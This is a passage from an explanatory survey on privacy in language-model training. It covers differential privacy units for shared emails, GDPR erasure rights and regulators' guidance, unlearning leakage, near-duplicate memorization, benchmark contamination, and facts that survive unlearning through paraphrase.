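| Example-level | The text of any one email | The model would be nearly the same if one of your emails had contained different text |
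| Fixed-graph | The text of every email involving one person (for Alice, emails 1 and 2) | The model would be nearly the same if every email you sent or received had contained different text |
| Node | One person and all their emails may be missing | The model would be nearly the same if none of the emails you sent or received had been in the corpus |

Fixed-graph privacy protects information about Alice's surgery even if all her correspondence is about it. But neighbouring corpora share the same hypergraph, so the guarantee doesn't hide that Alice uses the service or whom she writes to. Node privacy hides those facts too.

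In the running example, suppose all 40 documents about Alice's surgery are emails, of which she sent 10 and received 15. Protecting only what she sent covers 10 emails, while fixed-graph privacy covers 25. The 15 emails that other people sent to each other remain outside her unit.

Ganesh and colleagues chose fixed-graph privacy because nobody knows how to train a large model with node privacy. Under node privacy, even counting the emails in a hypergraph requires solving an optimisation problem with one variable per email. Training would require a comparable calculation for every parameter at every step.

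### Choosing which emails to keep

User sampling can't be applied directly to shared emails, because clipping Alice's average gradient does not limit what the emails she shares with Bob contribute through his gradient. Ganesh and colleagues instead choose a subset in which no person appears in more than k emails, and then use example sampling. Under fixed-graph privacy, choosing the subset uses none of the privacy budget as long as the choice depends only on who is attached to each email and not on the text.

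Choosing the largest such subset is easy when each email has one owner, because each person can keep any k of their own. When emails are shared, each one kept counts toward the limit of k for everyone on it, and the problem becomes NP-hard. No known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, finding the largest independent set in a graph, which is the largest set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. Each node becomes an email, and each edge becomes a person attached to the two emails at its ends. With k = 1, two emails can both stay only if they share no person, meaning that no edge joins their nodes. The largest permitted set of emails is therefore the largest independent set, and a fast method for the email problem would also solve the graph problem. The email problem remains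 hard even if every email has at most three people, and in general even an answer within a constant factor of the best is hard to find.

Ganesh and colleagues use a greedy method that sorts the emails by number of people, smallest first, and keeps each one unless it would put somebody over the limit. With k = 2, it handles the five emails as follows.

1. Keep email 1. Alice and Bob now have one each.
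2. Keep email 3. Bob has two and Dana has one.
3. Skip email 4, because Bob has reached his limit.
4. Keep email 5. Dana has two and Charlie has one.
5. Skip email 2, the only one with three people, again because of Bob.

Three emails remain, and no method could keep more. Bob is on four of the five, and at most two of those can stay.

The same example shows why the method falls short of node privacy. Without Alice and her two emails, the method would keep emails 3, 4 and 5. Email 4 is between Charlie and Bob, yet it enters the training data only if Alice is absent. In a large corpus, one person's presence could change the selection for many others. Ganesh and colleagues know of theoretical cases where this leaks information, but they call them extremely brittle and think a realistic attack is unlikely.

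The researchers tested this on real data, using 1.9 million abstracts from the preprint server arXiv and treating each paper's authors as its owners. With k = 2, the greedy method kept 370,019 abstracts, and the best possible selection had 374,663. With k = 3, the greedy method kept 475,831, and the best possible selection had 482,128. The greedy method therefore kept just over 1% fewer abstracts than the best possible selection, but the limit itself discards about 80% of the corpus with k = 2 and about 75% with k = 3.

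It also tends to discard papers with many authors, because they come last in the order and are the most likely to include someone who has reached the limit. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on the greedy selection and on a random selection of the same size, with the same noise. The model trained on the greedy selection did noticeably worse, by about as much as if ε had been smaller by a factor of √2 or more. Abstracts with more authors were at least as useful for training as a random sample.

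Ganesh and colleagues tried to correct this bias by alternating between papers with few and many authors. On the arXiv data, this didn't help at any ε from 4 to 64, because the more balanced selections were smaller and needed more noise. Repeating some of the selected abstracts improved the results even though it increased the bias, because it let people with few papers fill their allowance. In an artificial task where they could control the size of the bias, some correction helped.

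### Larger corpora and better noise

The greedy method checks one example at a time, which is slow for a very large corpus. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) introduces a parallel version. All users share one random ranking of the examples. In each round, every user below the limit proposes their highest-ranked remaining examples, as many as they can still contribute. The algorithm keeps an example only if all its owners propose it in the same round. Once a user reaches the limit, the algorithm drops the rest of that user's examples.

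Suppose the five emails are ranked 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, again with a limit of two. Alice proposes emails 1 and 2, Bob proposes 4 and 1, Charlie proposes 4 and 5, and Dana proposes 5 and 3. Emails 1, 4 and 5 have unanimous support, and selection ends after one round. Under the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the three-person email would be selected, so this method doesn't automatically put such emails last, although they still need more people to agree. Cohen-Addad and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how much data the method loses compared with the greedy one.

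Other recent work reduces the harm from the noise. In DP-SGD, the noise from each update accumulates in the parameters. A method called BandMF subtracts part of each update's noise over the next few updates. It works best when combined with the protection from random batches. But Ganesh and colleagues had no way to calculate the combined benefit for shared examples, so they had to use BandMF without counting the protection from random batches. On the arXiv data, it performed worse than DP-SGD at every ε.

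An existing scheme for random batches divides users into b groups and samples from each group in turn, but it has to discard every example shared by users in different groups. If each pair of users shares one example, only about 1/b of the corpus remains.

*Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) avoids the fixed groups. At each update, its algorithm draws every example with the same probability, then removes any that shares an owner with an example drawn in the previous b − 1 updates. Alice's emails can therefore take part in at most one of any b consecutive updates, though several may take part in that one.

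To calculate ε, Dong and Ganesh simulate the noisy updates many times. For each simulation, they need the ratio of the outcome's probability with Alice's data to its probability without it. Adding up every possible pattern of participation would take exponential time. But if j of her k emails take part in an update, the next b − 1 updates contain none of them, so the calculation can skip ahead b updates. If none takes part, it moves ahead by one. The calculation time therefore grows only in proportion to k.

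They tested the method by fine-tuning a small model on arXiv abstracts with at least two authors, keeping at most two abstracts per author. DP-SGD gave the lowest loss at ε = 1, and the new method did at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The two methods are identical when b = 1, so the new method can never do worse than DP-SGD if the developer also considers that setting.

The rule is somewhat wasteful because an example that the algorithm draws and then removes can still block others. Dong and Ganesh conjecture that the same ε would hold if only examples that took part could block others. Under that rule, removing one of Alice's emails early might allow more of them to take part later.

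### Knowing who is attached to each example

All these methods assume that the list of owners is already known. Emails list senders and recipients, and phone keyboard data can be linked to a phone's owner, but even these records identify accounts rather than people. Ponomareva and colleagues write that perfect labels for real people are essentially never available, so a guarantee usually applies to a user ID. If Alice has two accounts and ε is 1 for each, her ε may be 2. If she shares an account with her husband, their data forms one unit. Neither of them loses protection, but they share the limit of k examples.

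Photographs are harder because the developer would first have to identify everyone in them. Ganesh and colleagues leave such data aside and suggest falling back on a single owner or assuming a limit on how often each person appears.

Most web text has no usable record of who wrote it. Researchers can instead use another label in the data, as Charles and colleagues did with web domains. Chua and colleagues protected whole books in BookSum because the data set did not name the authors. Such a unit can be much larger than one person's writing and still leave out most of what that person wrote. If Alice describes her surgery on her blog, in a patients' forum and in a newspaper's comments, protecting each domain separately splits her posts across three units, along with posts by thousands of strangers.

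## Protecting a person whom other people write about

Under user-level DP, Alice's unit contains what she wrote, but she is the author of only 10 of the 40 documents about her surgery. The information in all 40 is about her, which makes her their data subject.

A data subject may not have written anything in the corpus. Brown and colleagues found an Enron email in which an employee sent a colleague the social security number of the employee's wife to arrange insurance. The wife did not work at Enron and has no unit of her own, so user-level DP protects her number only as part of the employee's unit. If the colleague copies the number into another email, it spans two units and loses that protection.

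### The argument that no unit fits a secret

Brown and colleagues illustrate the problem with a figure that shows the conversations about Alice's divorce after two stages of deletion. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question about custody and his message to Charlie. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves the message to Charlie. Alice never took part in that conversation, so even a unit containing every message she sent or received would not include it.

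From cases like this they build an argument with four premises.

1. Whether information is private depends on its context. They rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which expectations of privacy depend on the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which people pass it on. A crisis counsellor may tell an emergency service what Bob wrote if he is in danger, but may not tell anyone else.
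2. A secret has no fixed borders in text. Bob can write "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" without naming Alice, and a later message may simply describe her as single. It is unclear whether that message, or one about custody, belongs to the secret.
3. The group of people who know a secret has no fixed size. One person tells a few relatives about an illness, and another tells a large support group. No number of people marks the point where information stops being private.
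4. DP protects records, so somebody has to decide what a record is. A word or sentence is too small, and everything one user wrote still omits what others wrote about that user.

They conclude that no DP guarantee for records ensures privacy for text. Their table of example secrets shows how often the last premise matters. The first three columns below come from that table, and the last column shows the effect of user-level deletion in each case.

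| Information | Whose it is | Who knows it | What remains after deleting one owner's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal search history | One person | Only that person | Nothing |
| A message to a crisis helpline | One person | Two people | The counsellor's replies |
| The wife's social security number | One person | Three people | The employee's email |
| Alice's divorce | One or two people | Several people | Bob's messages |
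| A company credit card | Over 100 people | Over 100 people | Messages from all the other employees |
| The Panama Papers before publication | Over 100 people | Over 100 people | Messages from all the other reporters |

The Panama Papers were leaked financial and legal documents. About 300 journalists discussed them constantly in writing for a year before publishing anything, and the subject remained secret during that time. A developer who assumed that frequently mentioned information must be public would have been wrong in this case.

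The premises are convincing, but the remedy that Brown and colleagues propose has the same difficulty. They want developers to train language models only on text that people explicitly intended for the public. A neighbour who blogs about Alice's surgery may well intend everyone to read it, so a rule based on the author's intention would allow training on the post and give Alice no protection. If the rule depended on Alice's intention instead, the developer would have to work out whom each text is about and what that person would accept, which is hard for the reasons given in the second and third premises.

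### What differential privacy promises instead

A defender of DP can reply that it guarantees Alice only that contributing her own data will make little difference to what anyone can learn from the model, not that a secret will be kept. Brown and colleagues accept that this describes the mathematics. They write that DP protects privacy as far as withholding one user's data would, and that its guarantee holds however the documents are related. But they object to calling the result "privacy-preserving", because users may take the term to mean that their secrets are safe.

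The usual defence of DP's narrower promise is an example about smoking. Cynthia Dwork, who helped define DP in 2006, and Aaron Roth discuss it in their 2014 textbook. In the example, a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes now expects him to have higher medical costs and raises his premium. The study has harmed him, even if he took no part in it.

DP doesn't count the insurer's inference as a breach, because the study would have been almost as likely to report the link without the man's record. Suppose that the study satisfies DP with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and that with his record it would report the link 99% of the time and miss it 1% of the time. Without his record, it could miss the link at most e^0.1 times as often, or about 1.1% of the time. It would still report the link at least 98.9% of the time, so staying out of the study would hardly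 have helped him. A rule against the insurer's inference would have to prevent anyone from learning about smokers from the study, which would defeat its purpose. Frank McSherry, another of the four, has defended the same position by distinguishing a person's own secrets, which they can keep by withholding their data, from secrets about them, which others can learn without that data.

Brown and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that a model should be called privacy-preserving only if it ensures that a user's data can never appear "(or be inferable)" outside the context the user expected. By this standard, it matters less whose records made an inference possible.

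The smoking example is a good reason to tolerate general medical knowledge, but not to ignore Bob's message. The insurer can still draw the same conclusion from the study if a developer deletes every document about the smoker, whereas deleting all 40 documents about Alice leaves the retrained reference with no source for her surgery. The definition of DP allows a unit that contains every document about one person, whoever wrote it. With that unit, the insurer's inference would still not be a breach, but Alice's protection would cover Bob's message.

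Training with such a unit is difficult in practice because the developer must know whom every document is about, even when the document only hints at it. Brown and colleagues describe an even more exact ideal, "secret-level" DP, in which neighbouring corpora differ in one piece of private information. They point out that it requires knowing where each secret begins and ends, and DP's great advantage was that nobody had to know this. A single news article may also have hundreds of data subjects, so limiting the number of documents per person would discard even more text than it did for papers with several authors.

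Group privacy is a poor substitute. Suppose 12 other people wrote the remaining 30 documents. Removing everything by Alice and these 12 people would remove all information about the surgery. If ε is 1 for each user, the guarantee relative to that reduced corpus has ε = 13, so the probability of an output can differ by a factor of about 440,000. For a yes-or-no question about the surgery, that bound rules out almost nothing.

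### What the right to erasure covers

European law uses the data subject as its unit. Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), entitles a person to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her". The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Bob's email about Alice's surgery is therefore her personal data, although he wrote it.

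The right does not extend to everything about her, however. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, of which a person needs one:

- the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis exists;
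- the person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing;
- the organisation used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Even then, an organisation may refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, for a legal duty or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair, or for legal claims. The result may differ between documents about Alice. A developer might have a reason to keep a newspaper report about her that would not apply to a leaked hospital letter.

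Organisations often apply these exceptions badly. In 2025, 32 authorities examined the practice of 764 organisations, and more than a dozen authorities reported difficulties with the exceptions. Some organisations treated an exception as automatic. Some online publishers refused to delete names and photographs, citing free expression, without documenting how they had weighed it against the person's interests.

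Whether the right applies to a trained model as well as to its corpus depends on the model, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the regulation, only if, for any data subject in the training data, the probability of extracting that person's data directly from the model and the probability of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. An authority must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

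This test covers Alice even if she wrote none of the 40 documents. Like DP, it does not cover a smoker who appears nowhere in the corpus. Both also depend on the worst case, so a low average risk is not enough if one person's data remains easy to obtain. The EDPB counts DP in a developer's favour but doesn't specify a unit of protection, even though a guarantee for single sequences would give Alice little protection.

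Data subjects can exercise their rights against a model that is not anonymous. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, considers that this generally applies to large language models that can provide information about people. A developer does not have to keep a corpus searchable by name just to handle requests, but a person can help the developer find the data by supplying web addresses, a username or a photograph. The CNIL accepts that no general method can currently list everything a model's parameters retain about somebody. It recommends that developers of generative models test them with carefully chosen prompts, and a developer may ask the person for prompts that reveal the data.

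This procedure makes Alice responsible for much of the search. She can supply the addresses of pages she knows about, but she may not know that a friend discussed her recovery on a forum. She is even less likely to find the 10 documents that only imply the surgery. The chatbot could also get an answer about her from a web search, and changing the model would not prevent that.

### Blocking the answer instead

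The CNIL calls retraining on a corrected corpus the most effective response. Developers may combine several requests in one retraining. The normal deadline is one month, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. If retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters, provided the developer shows that they work and that users cannot get around them.

The balance depends on how sensitive the data is and how much the remedy costs. In one of the CNIL's examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that accurately describes public officials. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL warns that better unlearning methods could oblige developers to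 grant requests they can refuse today.

It also favors general filters against personal data over a list of people who have asked for erasure. The list changes the distribution of answers for exactly those people, which can help an attacker identify them, just as a conspicuous refusal to discuss Alice can.

The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can reduce harm, but notes that such measures may not work against someone who extracts data directly from the model. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the recipient can run them without the filter. Hutson, Whitney and Conrad are more sceptical than the CNIL, arguing in *Forget Me Not?* (2026) that filters and approximate unlearning often lack the precision that Article 17 demands. They recommend exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests and filters for everyday use.

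A public figure asked OpenAI to correct or delete false personal information that ChatGPT had produced. According to The Decoder, OpenAI refused, claiming that correcting the data would affect its ability to filter out all information about the person. Blocking every prompt that contained the name was possible but too cumbersome as a lasting solution. A name filter is also imprecise, because it blocks harmless facts and information about other people with the same name, and it may miss a description such as "the mayor's brother".

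Other complaints concern statements that no training document contains. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, 2026) describes a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murdering two of his children. The answer gave his full name and some details that resembled his real life. The privacy group noyb complained in March 2025, and Ireland's data-protection authority now has the case. Deleting documents about the man would be an unreliable remedy, because none of them contained the accusation. The CNIL lets people object to such fabricated statements, so the law here concerns what the model states about a person as well as what its developer collected.

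Enforcement has so far settled little. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Court of Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026. However, the EDPB says that if a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, data protection authorities may order the erasure of part or all of the dataset, or of the model itself, if that is proportionate.

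### Measuring removal for people with unusual data

The EDPB's phrase "any data subject" is a problem for most tests of unlearning, which choose the forget set at random and report an average. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that average hides greater privacy risks for people with unusual data. A minority here is any group that is rare in the training data, whether or not it is a social minority.

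One of their experiments used phone numbers in the Enron emails. The Houston area code, 713, occurs 135,307 times, while 484, for Allentown in Pennsylvania, occurs once. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and then tried to unlearn 100 of them. They built the forget set in three ways:

- They picked 100 emails at random.
- They took the same 100 emails but changed every area code to 484 before fine-tuning.
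- They picked 100 emails whose area codes were already among the rarest.

The second version isolates the effect of the area code, because everything else in the emails is identical. The retrained reference is the same in both versions, since it is trained only on the other 9,900 emails.

To measure what remained, they used membership inference. An attack's AUC is the probability that it gives a random email from the forget set a higher score than a random email the model never saw. Their leakage score is

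(AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained reference) / AUC of the retrained reference.

A score of zero means the attack does equally well on both models. If the attack is right half the time on the retrained reference, a score of 0.3 means it is right 65% of the time on the unlearned model. A negative score means the method overshot, which also distinguishes the model from the reference. The table gives results for an attack that uses the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

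| Method | Random emails | Same emails with code 484 | Emails with naturally rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |

SCRUB pushes the model away from its earlier predictions on the forget set while preserving them elsewhere. It achieved almost nothing here. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. Langevin unlearning continues training on the remaining data with DP-SGD. Wei and colleagues found that it gave the best balance between leakage and general performance, but it also adds noise during the original training, which may account for some of its advantage.

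Rare data leaked more in every row. Changing only the area code raised leakage by about half before any unlearning, which means much of the extra leakage arises when the model first learns the emails. Gradient ascent cut leakage by about two-thirds for the naturally rare emails, compared with half for the random ones. But the method was unstable, and on another task with the same emails it seriously damaged the model's predictions.

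Wei and colleagues report at least 20% more leakage for rare data in most of their comparisons, which also covered email domains and the dates of court judgments. There were exceptions with Llama-2 7B, a larger model from Meta, where gradient ascent overshot, scoring −0.625 on the random emails and −0.517 on the naturally rare ones. The altered emails are also an imperfect test of unique data because all 100 have the same area code, which the model could learn as a small pattern.

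These experiments treat each individual as a single record instead of collecting every email about one person. They test whether an attacker can recognise an email, not whether the model still provides the phone number. A model could get a perfect score and still have learned the number from an email outside the forget set.

Being rarely mentioned can therefore help or harm a person. If someone appears in only two documents, a developer has less to find and the model has fewer chances to learn about that person. But the model may remember each document better if it is unusual. A person with hundreds of mentions needs a much larger forget set, and Wei and colleagues found that gradient ascent was highly sensitive to the size of the forget set and could badly degrade the model. Alice has 40 documents, and a method that works well on 100 random emails could still fail on hers in either of these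 ways.

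## Copies, near copies and paraphrases of the same content

A forget set lists documents, but other documents may have the same content. If a friend copies Alice's email about her surgery into a forum post and changes a few words, deleting the email leaves nearly all of its text in the corpus. Another friend might retell the story in completely different words. A developer needs a rule for deciding which of these texts to group with the email. The rule also affects differential privacy, because a guarantee for single examples weakens with each additional example that contains the content.

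### Shared strings of tokens

Most rules look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) defines a text x as a member of a corpus if x shares at least one n-gram with some document in the corpus. If n is the full length of x, only an exact copy counts. With a smaller n, documents that share only a phrase with x also count.

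Small edits can make this rule miss related text. If each word is one token, "I had surgery on my knee in March" and "Alice had surgery on her knee in March" share no run longer than three tokens ("had surgery on" and "knee in March"), so they count as unrelated for any n above 3.

Liu and colleagues tested how much such a rule misses when a developer uses it to remove text.

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
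2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded each case where it produced the next 25 exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 sequences.
3. They deleted every passage in the corpus that shared an n-gram with one of the recorded sequences.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text and repeated the test.

The new model is a retrained reference, so a faulty unlearning method can't explain what it still produces. It completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences with n = 50, which removes only exact copies of the 50-token sequences, and about 1% with n = 5. Both rates were fairly stable for models from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

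The strictest filter, n = 5, kept only 69% of the corpus, because many runs of five tokens are ordinary phrases. Exact filtering kept 99.95%, and n = 10 kept 98.4%.

To find out why the sequences survived, the researchers searched the original corpus for text similar to a random few of them and found near copies of every one. Many came from templates. A genealogy website, for instance, follows each surname with the same questions about the family's origin and coat of arms. If a developer deletes the page for one surname, a model trained on the other surnames' pages can still complete it, because the prompt supplies the name. Under stricter filters, the surviving sequences were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that text.

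Most of these completions are harmless. A template would not help a model complete Alice's phone number, because the near copies contain other people's numbers. But if a near copy contains Alice's number, the exact filter leaves that copy in the corpus.

Liu and colleagues then tried to defeat the rule. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens that the models could not have seen. For each text they produced 2,000 damaged versions, none of which shared an n-gram with the original, and fine-tuned models on them. When they replaced half the tokens in each version with random ones, even a model with half a billion parameters learned to reproduce the original exactly. Randomly changing the case of letters also generally worked, because a tokenizer splits "SuRgErY" into different tokens from "surgery". Short chunks of the original, padded with random tokens, mostly failed. Larger models reproduced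 the originals more often.

Each damaged version omits much of the text, but together they contain all of it. Example-level DP would not rule out this attack either, because the text is spread over 2,000 examples. The case is artificial because whoever builds such a corpus must already have the whole text. The researchers did not achieve the same result with naturally occurring documents. They suggest that a unit of data could be a group of similar sequences instead of a single sequence.

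### How much a near copy adds

Treating similar sequences as a group requires deciding how similar they must be. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy helps a model memorize the original. They had a language model write 200 passages of 100 tokens each and planted 100 of them in public-domain books. Each planted passage appeared ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then trained an existing model on the books for one pass and ran membership inference on the original passages. A higher AUC indicated stronger memorization.

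They also trained models on one to ten exact copies and looked for the number of copies that gave the same AUC. From this they calculated ρ, the weight of one altered version relative to an exact copy. An altered version adds as much as an exact copy at ρ = 1 and nothing at ρ = 0. The table shows results for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
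| 10 random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 20 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

According to the paper's abstract, a near copy can count for as much as 0.8 of an exact copy. With 10% of the tokens replaced, this fraction (ρ) was between 0.60 and 0.65 in four models from different developers, so two such near copies together count for more than one exact copy.

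Shared wording matters much more than shared meaning. Plausible replacements gave a ρ only 0.11 higher than random ones, and replacing five more tokens cancelled that advantage. The three sets of paraphrases follow the same pattern. GPT-4o's versions shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, while Llama's shared fewer than 8. A paraphrase that shared no phrases with the original would presumably add very little. The main tests used pretrained models with fewer than three billion parameters, and Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

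Paraphrases can still harm Alice when ρ is low, because the experiment measured only memory of one exact passage. If 20 friends describe her surgery in their own words, each description adds little to the model's memory of another's wording, but all 20 state that she had surgery.

*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), Imperial College London's news article about this research, says that partially modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much to memorization as exact copies. The experiments support this for small edits but not for paraphrases. The article's example is a team whose members ask a chatbot to improve an email, rewrite slides and draft talking points about one confidential project. The model may memorize a paragraph that they all paste in with small changes. If each member instead describes the project in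 different words, the model probably won't memorize anyone's wording but could still learn about the project.

### What deduplication leaves behind

Developers usually delete repeated text before training (deduplication). This also makes example-level DP more useful, because the full guarantee applies to a secret that remains in only one sequence. Near copies reduce this benefit, because each one that contains the secret counts as another example in the group-privacy bound, whatever its ρ.

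Shilov and colleagues looked for near copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its creators had already removed documents that closely resembled others, which cut its size by about half. The researchers chose 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times, scanned 5% of the corpus for similar text, and scaled up the counts. On average, each sequence had about 4,000 near copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Some of these near copies came from templates, such as the almost identical Wikipedia articles about French communes.

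A more thorough method deletes any run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. But two well-placed changes to a 100-token passage are enough to break every such run. The researchers estimate that this method would leave about 2,500 near copies per sequence within 20 edits, and about 6,000 within 30. Near copies at these distances still had a ρ above 0.3. Matching runs of 20 tokens would catch more of them but also delete more useful text.

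The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated text, so these counts are a poor guide to how often a typical private email is repeated. But they do show that a developer can't assume each text occurs only once after standard deduplication.

### Reworded test questions

Much of the research on paraphrases in training data is about test contamination rather than removing knowledge. A model that has trained on a test's questions gets a score that overstates its ability, so developers search their corpora for those questions. They usually search by matching n-grams, which misses reworded questions.

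In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much a model could gain from reworded test questions. One example is a school maths problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day". The numbers and the answer stay the same, but the rest of the problem is reworded in the same way, so a search for shared runs of ten tokens finds nothing.

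After training on reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Meta's Llama 2 13B improved its accuracy on the original questions from 54.8% to 89.9%. When the answer options were also reworded, it reached 85.9%. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

This was an extreme test, because the model trained on the reworded MMLU questions 16 times. The researchers also held back no questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. But practice alone is unlikely to explain a gain of over 30 points across 57 subjects, so the model had probably learned many of the answers.

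Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for naturally occurring paraphrases. Under their broader definition, a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A more general problem with the same solution therefore counts, even if it shares no wording with the test item.

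They searched all the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its corpus. For each test item, they shortlisted training texts with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). Another language model then judged whether up to 100 candidates from each of five data sets were duplicates. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. The standard n-gram filters and other published methods they tried each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the methods removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because the judge missed some and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data.

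To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers fine-tuned models on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Each of these problems had four duplicates among 10,000 training examples, in line with the rate they had estimated from the real corpus. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on these problems than models trained without the duplicates. But they also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the puzzles, which had no duplicates in the training data.

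Most of the gain therefore came from general skill at this kind of puzzle, and only about 3 to 6 points depended on having seen a reworded version of the particular problem. A separate experiment with the Python exercises gave a similar result. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the copied exercises and 2.4 on the others, while reworded versions raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 respectively.

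The puzzle results are therefore stronger evidence that paraphrases get past filters than that a model learns a particular item from paraphrases. Alice's surgery is more like an MMLU answer than a puzzle, because a model can't work it out through better reasoning.

### Unlearned models and reworded questions

Wording can also mislead a developer who tries to remove a fact after training. Many experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then use an unlearning method to remove what it learned about some of them. No other training text mentions these authors, so a reference model retrained without them could only guess at the answers. Any correct answer that is hard to guess therefore suggests that unlearning failed.

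Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent that pushes less on answers the model has already mostly forgotten. They asked the model which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. Before unlearning, it answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, from 1.00 to 0.20. Unlearning appeared successful by both measures, but the model still gave the fact.

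Li and colleagues call the cause the *squeezing effect*. The probabilities of all possible answers to a question must add up to 1, so when training lowers one, others must rise. Suppose that a model gives the answer in the forget set a probability of 80%, a paraphrase of it 15%, and all answers that omit the fact 5%. Unlearning then cuts the first to 1%. If the others keep their relative sizes, each new probability is

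π_new(y) = π_old(y) · (1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.80).

The probability of the paraphrase rises from 15% to about 74%, so the model still reveals the fact about three times out of four, even though the answer in the forget set has almost disappeared. Real training won't exactly preserve the proportions between the remaining answers, but the researchers argue that most of the lost probability goes to answers that were already likely, which tend to mean the same thing.

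Further training can eventually suppress the alternatives too, but it can also damage the model's output. *ReLearn* (2025) describes a "probability seesaw" in which gradient ascent and NPO first push down the most likely next token, and the second most likely takes its place. If training continues, the probability spreads over random tokens and the model's output becomes incoherent. In an example from Li and colleagues, gradient ascent produced an answer that only repeated the word "always", yet scored a perfect zero on measures of leakage.

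Rewording the question can also bring an answer back. *TULIP* (2026) reports that on TOFU's reworded questions, forget quality, which measures how closely a model resembles the retrained reference, dropped sharply for NPO and its variant SimNPO. It held up much better for TULIP's own method, which changes the model's internal states at the point where the answer becomes readable. The paper's explanation is that NPO and SimNPO make the answer less likely only after the original wording of the question.

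*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the probability that models assign to the correct answer across different English versions of the same question. After unlearning with SimNPO, versions with a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", produced a higher probability than other versions 67.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for versions with a different word order. But the modal-verb versions had already done so 77.7% of the time before unlearning, so their lead may just reflect questions that were already easier for the models.

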